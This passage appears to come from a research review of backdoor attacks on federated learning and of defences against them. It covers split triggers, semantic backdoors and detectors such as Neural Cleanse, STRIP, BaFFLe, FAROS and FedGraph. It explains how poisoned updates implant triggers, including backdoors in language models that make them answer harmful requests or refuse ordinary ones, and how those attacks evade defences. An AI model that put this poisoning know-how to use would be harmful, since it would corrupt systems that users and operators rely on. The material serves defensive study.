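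Excluding the small convolutional networks in their original setting, the effect of splitting ranged from −16.5 to +18.5 points. On those networks, the attack lost up to 56 points, mainly because Lian and colleagues had chosen the number of passes through the malicious clients' data so that the complete trigger worked. Two passes were often too few for single pieces of the trigger. On MNIST, the split attack either succeeded or failed almost completely, depending on the repetition. With six passes, the best setting for both attacks, splitting gained 0.8 to 8.7 points on average.

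The strength of the attack by Liu and colleagues also comes mostly from using 14 clients. On CIFAR-10, 14 clients with the complete trigger scored 58.2 points higher than one such client after 100 honest rounds. Giving the 14 clients different combinations of pieces of the trigger added another 9.1 points.

### Repeating the original attack

Lian and colleagues also repeated Xie and colleagues' single-shot attack on CIFAR-10, with scaled updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. The replication was partial because they matched the original scaling but kept their own learning rate.

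All versions reached 90% to 98% backdoor accuracy after the last malicious update. After 100 honest rounds, the four clients with pieces of the trigger were 8.5 points ahead of a single client that had attacked once, so the original advantage reappeared. But four clients with the complete trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single client. A single client that attacked four times was only 6.1 points behind them, and ahead of the four clients with pieces. Xie and colleagues had also found, in their appendix, that repeated attacks by one client did better on CIFAR-10.

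### What the model learns from the pieces

No model had necessary composition. The table counts the models in each class when the attack stopped, with 60 models per attack.

| Attack | Necessary composition | Partial composition | Independently effective piece | Not implanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients, complete trigger | 0 | 57 | 0 | 3 |
| Four clients, one piece each | 0 | 24 | 19 | 17 |
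| Four clients, two overlapping pieces each | 0 | 51 | 5 | 4 |

Models trained on the complete trigger also fail the test for necessary composition, so the failure is not specific to split triggers. Neither kind of training makes the model depend on all four bars. Clients with one piece train it to react to a single bar. Clients with the complete trigger never train it on pictures with three bars and the correct label, so it isn't penalised for reacting to three. An attacker who wanted necessary composition would probably have to add such pictures.

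A model's response to single pieces of the trigger distinguishes the attacks much better. The best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the complete trigger's backdoor accuracy in models trained on pieces, and 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. Using the complete trigger instead of the best piece added a median of 13.2 points in the first group and 76.0 in the second.

Splitting the trigger among clients therefore produces several triggers that each partly work alone. The complete trigger can outperform the pieces even though no client trained on it, because an input with four bars contains four separate cues for the same label.

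Xie and colleagues had described something closer to a composite trigger. In one of their examples, the model classified a handwritten 4 correctly when the image carried any one bar, but as a 2 when it carried all four. They observed that some pieces had low backdoor accuracy even when the complete trigger worked well. They examined more such MNIST digits in round 16, six rounds after the attack began, while Lian and colleagues measured the pieces after 20 or 200 rounds of attack. Single bars may need more rounds of attack to become effective, but neither group tested this directly.

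Giving each client two overlapping pieces made the backdoor last longer. On CIFAR-10, these models kept 10 to 14 points more backdoor accuracy after 100 honest rounds than models trained on single pieces. They used half the trigger pixels and did about as well as models trained on the complete trigger.

### Pieces in the corners

The results above come from bars placed close together, as in the original attack. In exploratory runs, Lian and colleagues moved the four bars to the four corners of the picture. The table shows how many percentage points splitting added or removed, at the stop and 100 rounds later. Each comparison uses the same attackers and bar positions.

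| Data and network | Bars close together | Bars in the corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6 / −9.6 | +7.1 / +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7 / −16.5 | +5.8 / +10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, ResNet-18 | −1.2 / −7.0 | +6.8 / +18.5 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | −1.2 / −1.3 | +1.5 / +2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | +0.1 / +0.1 | +0.2 / +0.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | −56.1 / −38.3 | −63.0 / −35.1 |
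| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | −53.8 / −54.0 | −62.9 / −48.4 |

In the first four rows, splitting helped only when the bars were in the corners, and it did so in every repetition. Moving the bars there improved almost only the split attack. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the move raised the split attack's backdoor accuracy after 100 rounds by 28.5 points and the complete trigger's by only 2.3. The last two rows use the two-pass setting, which had too few passes for the split attack even when the pieces were close together. Lian and colleagues did not repeat the corner test with more passes.

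Xie and colleagues had found the opposite, with low backdoor accuracy on all three image datasets when the pieces were in the corners. They suspected that the bars were too far apart for a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of an image, to recognise them as one trigger. That distance would not matter if each bar works as a trigger on its own. Xie and colleagues also used four scaled updates, whereas the newer corner runs used many unscaled ones. It is not yet clear which difference explains the conflicting results, or whether the newer runs benefited from the distance between the bars or from their position at the edge.

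### Whether splitting hides the attack

With equal numbers of attackers, splitting the trigger did not help the backdoor pass the server's defences. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and the trigger's bars close together, backdoor accuracy under FLAME was 27.7% with the complete trigger and 8.8% with the pieces. FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes on a few clean images, accepted 63.5% of the malicious updates with the complete trigger and 58.2% of those with pieces.

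A server can also try to repair the finished model. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model give every input the same label, then trains the model to ignore that pattern. Lian and colleagues tested whether this would remove the complete trigger but leave a single piece working, which did not happen in any model. The position of the bars again affected the results. With the bars in the corners, the repair left the split backdoor at 58.4% and the complete one at 35.4%, widening the gap between them from 7.1 to 23 points. With the bars close together, the split backdoor was lower after the repair, at 11.7% compared with 20.9% for the complete one.

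## What the type of backdoor changes for detection

Neural Cleanse can search for a distributed trigger because the trigger is still a pattern added to an image, but a model that labels green cars as birds has no such pattern to find. Defences look for different traces of an attack, so success against one type of backdoor is weak evidence about another. Krum, for example, worked against a pixel-pattern backdoor but not against one that used edge-case handwriting.

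Label flipping is the easiest type to detect because accuracy on the flipped class collapses. A server that measures accuracy separately for each class will detect the drop if it has correctly labelled test images of that class.

### Finding an added trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start with a finished model and a set of clean pictures. For each label $y$, they search for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to pictures of every other class. The pattern has colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly it covers each pixel. The search minimises

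$$\ell\big(y,\ f^*((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

over the clean pictures $x$. The first term is small when the model answers $y$, and the second is small when the pattern covers little of the picture. If an attacker has planted a trigger for one label, a small pattern is enough for that label, while the others need much larger ones.

Suppose the smallest patterns for five labels have sizes 12, 70, 80, 90 and 95. The median is 80, and the median distance from it is 10. The method multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to get a unit of 14.8, and flags any label whose pattern size is more than two units below the median. The pattern of size 12 is 4.6 units below, so the method flags its label.

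The test distinguished all six backdoored models from their clean versions, but it also flagged uninfected labels in two of the backdoored models (23 in one and one in the other). On handwritten digits, the attacker's square had 16 pixels and the reconstructed pattern had 12. Retraining the models on pictures with the reconstructed pattern and correct labels cut backdoor accuracy from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. On traffic signs, however, the test missed square triggers larger than about a fifth of the picture and became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 labels had their own trigger.

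Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as unexpected behaviour that occurs if and only if someone adds a trigger. The green-car model has no backdoor by that definition, and their search is not designed to detect its behaviour. Green paint does not make the model label ships or dogs as birds, so there may be no unusually small pattern for "bird". Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) report that existing detectors fail when the attacker targets only one or a few chosen pictures, because there is no trigger to reconstruct. The search can also miss an added trigger that is not a fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, give the example of a change to the style of the whole image.

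*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming picture with several others and records the model's answers. The answers varied when an ordinary 8 was blended with other digits, but when the 8 carried a trigger, the model gave the attacker's label, 7, every time. Little variation therefore suggests a trigger. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean inputs, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs overall.

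STRIP works against triggers that affect pictures of any class. Gao and colleagues planted a CIFAR-10 trigger that worked on pictures from seven source classes 98.2% of the time, but much less often on ships and trucks. They conclude that STRIP does not work against class-specific triggers like this one, because setting a suitable threshold would require examples that contain the trigger.

Möllering's Definition 5 applies to one source class at a time, so it does not distinguish these two kinds of trigger. Two trojan backdoors can both meet the definition even though STRIP detects only one of them. The green-car backdoor is also class-specific, and blending a green car with a ship may hide the features that activate the backdoor.

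### Counting errors by class

Möllering wanted to detect semantic backdoors without giving up secure aggregation, so the thesis's three defences all examine the combined model. The simplest tracks how the model's errors are distributed among the classes. After each round, the server runs the new model on a labelled test set. For each class $y$, it calculates $e(y)$, the share of pictures from other classes that the model labels $y$. One measure adds up the differences between all pairs of classes, and another adds up the changes since the previous round:

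$$M_1 = \sum_{\{y,\,y'\}} |e(y) - e(y')|, \qquad M_2 = \sum_{y} |e_{G^t}(y) - e_{G^{t-1}}(y)|.$$

Suppose the model has three classes and $e(y)$ is 2% for each, so $M_1$ is zero. If a malicious update raises $e(\text{bird})$ to 5%, two pairs of classes each differ by 3 percentage points and $M_1$ rises to 6. The server restores the previous model if the new $M_1$ is more than three standard deviations from the mean of the last ten accepted rounds.

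The defence must rely on side effects, such as other pictures that the malicious update also pushes towards "bird", because its measures can hardly detect the green cars themselves. At 78% accuracy, the model makes 2,200 errors on 10,000 test pictures, or about 220 for each label it predicts. Five more green cars labelled "bird" would be hard to distinguish from the other errors.

Möllering tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with a malicious client in every tenth round. In 18 runs with $M_1$, using absolute or squared differences, it kept backdoor accuracy near zero in 13 and failed in five. With absolute differences, it detected 87% of malicious updates on average and raised false alarms in 15% of honest rounds. With squared differences, it detected 77% and raised false alarms in 9%. Main-task accuracy stayed at about 78%. These averages include the failed runs. For the successful runs alone,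 the thesis reports detection above 90% and false alarms of 8%.

Results with $M_2$ were less consistent. Of 18 runs with the same threshold, nine succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed. Möllering also tried a threshold of two standard deviations and counted errors by the pictures' true class. This detected 98% of malicious updates, but it also rejected 82% to 91% of honest rounds, and main-task accuracy fell to 69% in one version and 47% in another. Rejected rounds do not count towards the mean, so a threshold that is too tight probably stops adjusting as the model changes.

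One of the failures with $M_1$ involved green cars, and backdoor accuracy remained high throughout training. In another run, the same settings stopped the racing-stripe backdoor. The moving threshold may explain the failure, because if the server misses an early malicious update, the extra errors become part of the recent average and later malicious updates stand out less. The clean model also already labelled some green cars as birds, so the attacker may have needed to change less. One example does not show that green cars are generally harder to protect.

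### Clustering activations

Möllering's next defence adapts a method from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). A network's activations are the values its internal units take for a given input. Real birds and green cars should produce different activations, even though the model labels both "bird". The defence takes the 192 activations from the last hidden layer, compresses them to between three and 15 numbers, and divides the pictures with each predicted label into two clusters. Two clearly separate clusters would suggest a backdoor.

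The original method clusters the training data, including the poisoned examples. A federated server has no training data, so Möllering used the test set and added the pictures with the backdoor feature. This favoured the defence, since a real server would not know which pictures to add. A random test set of 10,000 pictures with CIFAR-10's proportions would include only about two cars in front of a striped wall.

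The defence still failed because the silhouette scores, which measure how clearly the clusters separate, varied too much between models. Möllering compared five clean models with the same five after an attack with the striped-wall backdoor. The average score was 0.36 for the clean models and 0.45 for the poisoned ones. A threshold of 0.43 flagged all five poisoned models but also four of the five clean ones. A threshold of 0.49 flagged only one clean model but only two of the poisoned ones.

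Möllering was surprised, because it should not matter to a network whether a feature occurs naturally or someone has added it. But the earlier work on trojan triggers differs in more than the type of backdoor, and the number of poisoned pictures in each cluster may matter as much as how natural the trigger is.

### Asking clients to vote

In the third defence, clients check the combined model on their own data. The server sends each selected client the new model and the ten before it. The client applies one of the error measures and either rejects the new model or begins training. If at least three clients reject it, the server restores the previous model.

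The best version detected 80% of malicious updates, raised false alarms in 8% of honest rounds, and had a main-task accuracy of 78%. If an attack came every ten rounds, one malicious update would get through about every 50 rounds. Dividing the test pictures between the server and the clients gave detection rates of 75% to 84%, with false alarms in 11% to 22% of honest rounds. The extra models made each download 11 times as large.

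Möllering considers the thesis's security requirements met, but that judgement is too generous given the failed runs. The defence also assumes that the first few rounds are clean, because it needs earlier models for comparison. The experiments covered only CIFAR-10 and an attacker who did not adapt to the defence.

*BaFFLe*, by Andreina and colleagues, builds on the voting idea. It replaces the summed measures with a list of changes in each class's errors, counted both by true class and by predicted class. With ten classes, each round gives a point with 20 coordinates. A client votes to reject the new model if its point is unusually isolated compared with those of recent models. In the main tests, each client compared the new model with 20 earlier ones, and five votes out of ten were enough to reject it.

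Andreina and colleagues tested the striped-wall backdoor on CIFAR-10 and label flipping on handwritten characters. The table gives false-alarm rates for three ways of dividing the data between server and clients.

| Who checks the model | CIFAR-10, semantic backdoor | Handwriting, label flipping | Malicious updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | None |
| Server | 11.4–19.3% | 0–17.9% | None |
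| Both | 2.9–4.3% | 0% | None |

None of the clients that checked the model had pictures with the backdoor feature, which supports the explanation that the method detects side effects of the backdoor. The differences between clients' data also helped when the attacker knew the defence and tested its update before submitting it. In that experiment, the clients and server together missed no malicious updates, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of the three data splits.

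With ten earlier models instead of 20, *BaFFLe* still detected at least 90% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 but missed every one on handwriting data. Label flipping should be easier to detect, but the two experiments also used different data, so the type of backdoor may not explain the difference in detection.

The main tests also started from a nearly finished model, and each of the five runs included only three malicious updates. Even if all 15 were detected, the true miss rate could be as high as 18%. A single client carried out the attack, so the tests did not show whether the vote withstands a group of lying clients. Andreina and colleagues estimate that the vote could tolerate three lying clients out of ten if half the honest clients misjudge the model.

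*BaFFLe* describes a check designed for semantic backdoors and suggests that other types would need their own checks. Wang and colleagues had already found in *Neural Cleanse* that looking for errors skewed towards the target label consistently failed to detect a trojan backdoor in a traffic-sign model. The trigger for that backdoor never appears in ordinary test pictures, and training on it does not necessarily cause the side effects that *BaFFLe* relies on.

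### Comparing clients' updates

Many recent defences look for malicious updates before the server combines them. *FAROS* exaggerates differences between updates and then groups similar ones. It raises the size of each normalised entry to a power $\varphi_t$ and keeps its sign. With $\varphi_t = 2$, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger goes from three times the smaller to nine times. The power depends on how much the clients disagree in that round:

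$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-kD_t},$$

where $D_t$ measures the spread of the updates' directions and $k$ sets how quickly the power falls as the spread grows. Similar updates get a higher power because a careful attacker may be imitating honest clients. But honest clients with similar data also produce a small spread, so a small $D_t$ is not in itself evidence of an attack. The defence then finds a core group of clients whose updates agree closely and judges the others by their similarity to the group's average.

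The threat model in *FAROS* covers inputs with an embedded trigger. The paper's detection method does not search for that trigger, so it could in principle also detect a backdoor activated by green cars. Detection would depend on how much the malicious update differs from honest ones, and results on embedded triggers cannot establish that difference for green cars.

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite observation, that malicious clients' updates resemble one another more than honest updates do because malicious clients share a goal. The setting is several organisations fine-tuning a language model together. The server draws a graph with each client as a point and connects two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then computes how many connections each client has, how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others,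 and how close it is to the rest. Using these numbers, the server clusters the clients, looks for a group that contains more than half of them, and ignores any client outside it.

The experiments used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and three language models. All five attacks added triggers to text. The table gives the percentage of Llama 2's answers that were what the attacker wanted under a text version of the *BadNets* attack. Each cell gives the percentage without the trigger, then with it.

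| Attacker's aim | Plain averaging | With FedGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 44.0 / 48.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Express negative sentiment | 0.0 / 70.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Refuse ordinary requests | 0.0 / 50.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Misclassify text | 51.0 / 73.2 | 34.2 / 45.9 |

The sentiment and refusal attacks produced clear backdoors, and FedGraph removed them. The attack on harmful requests worked almost as well without the trigger, so it mostly weakened the model's refusals in general, which is a serious failure but not behaviour hidden behind a trigger. For misclassification, much of the remaining "success" also occurred without the trigger, much like the ordinary errors that inflate backdoor accuracy elsewhere.

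Chen and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 95.5% and a false-positive rate of 2.33%. They state in the abstract that FedGraph consistently reduces backdoor accuracy to below 10%, but their detailed results include exceptions, even outside the misclassification task. With Llama 2, one attack still obtained answers to 21% of harmful requests, and another caused refusals 18% of the time. The paper compares FedGraph with FLAME and FreqFed, which also examine individual updates, but not with a method like *BaFFLe* that tests the combined model.

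### What secure aggregation leaves visible

Tests of the combined model can work with ordinary secure aggregation, but FAROS and FedGraph cannot, because they compare individual updates. In Möllering's design, a client that rejects the model sends no update, and the protocol treats that client as disconnected.

| Defence | What it examines | Compatible with secure aggregation | Backdoors it was tested on or designed for |
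|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by class | Combined model | Yes | Semantic |
| Möllering's activation clustering | Combined model | Yes | Semantic, without success |
| *BaFFLe* | Combined model | Yes | Semantic and label flipping |
| *Neural Cleanse* | Finished model | Yes | Trojan |
| *STRIP* | Inputs during use | Yes | Trojan, with triggers that work on any class |
| *FAROS* | Individual updates | No | Embedded triggers |
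| *FedGraph* | Individual updates | No | Triggers added to text |

If the server tests only the combined model and rejects it, it loses the honest clients' work from that round and does not learn which client to exclude. Suppose the server selects ten clients at random each round, and malicious clients always attack. If 1% of all clients are malicious, about 10% of rounds contain at least one of them. If 10% are malicious, the figure is about 65%, so even a perfect detector would have to discard most rounds. A defence that sees individual updates can drop the malicious ones and keep the rest.

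Möllering proposes running the training inside protected hardware on each client's device to limit what a malicious client can do. The client would commit to its data at the start, and the hardware would send the update directly to the server. An attacker could still label green cars as birds before training began, but could no longer change the training objective or scale up the update. The thesis describes this extension without testing it.
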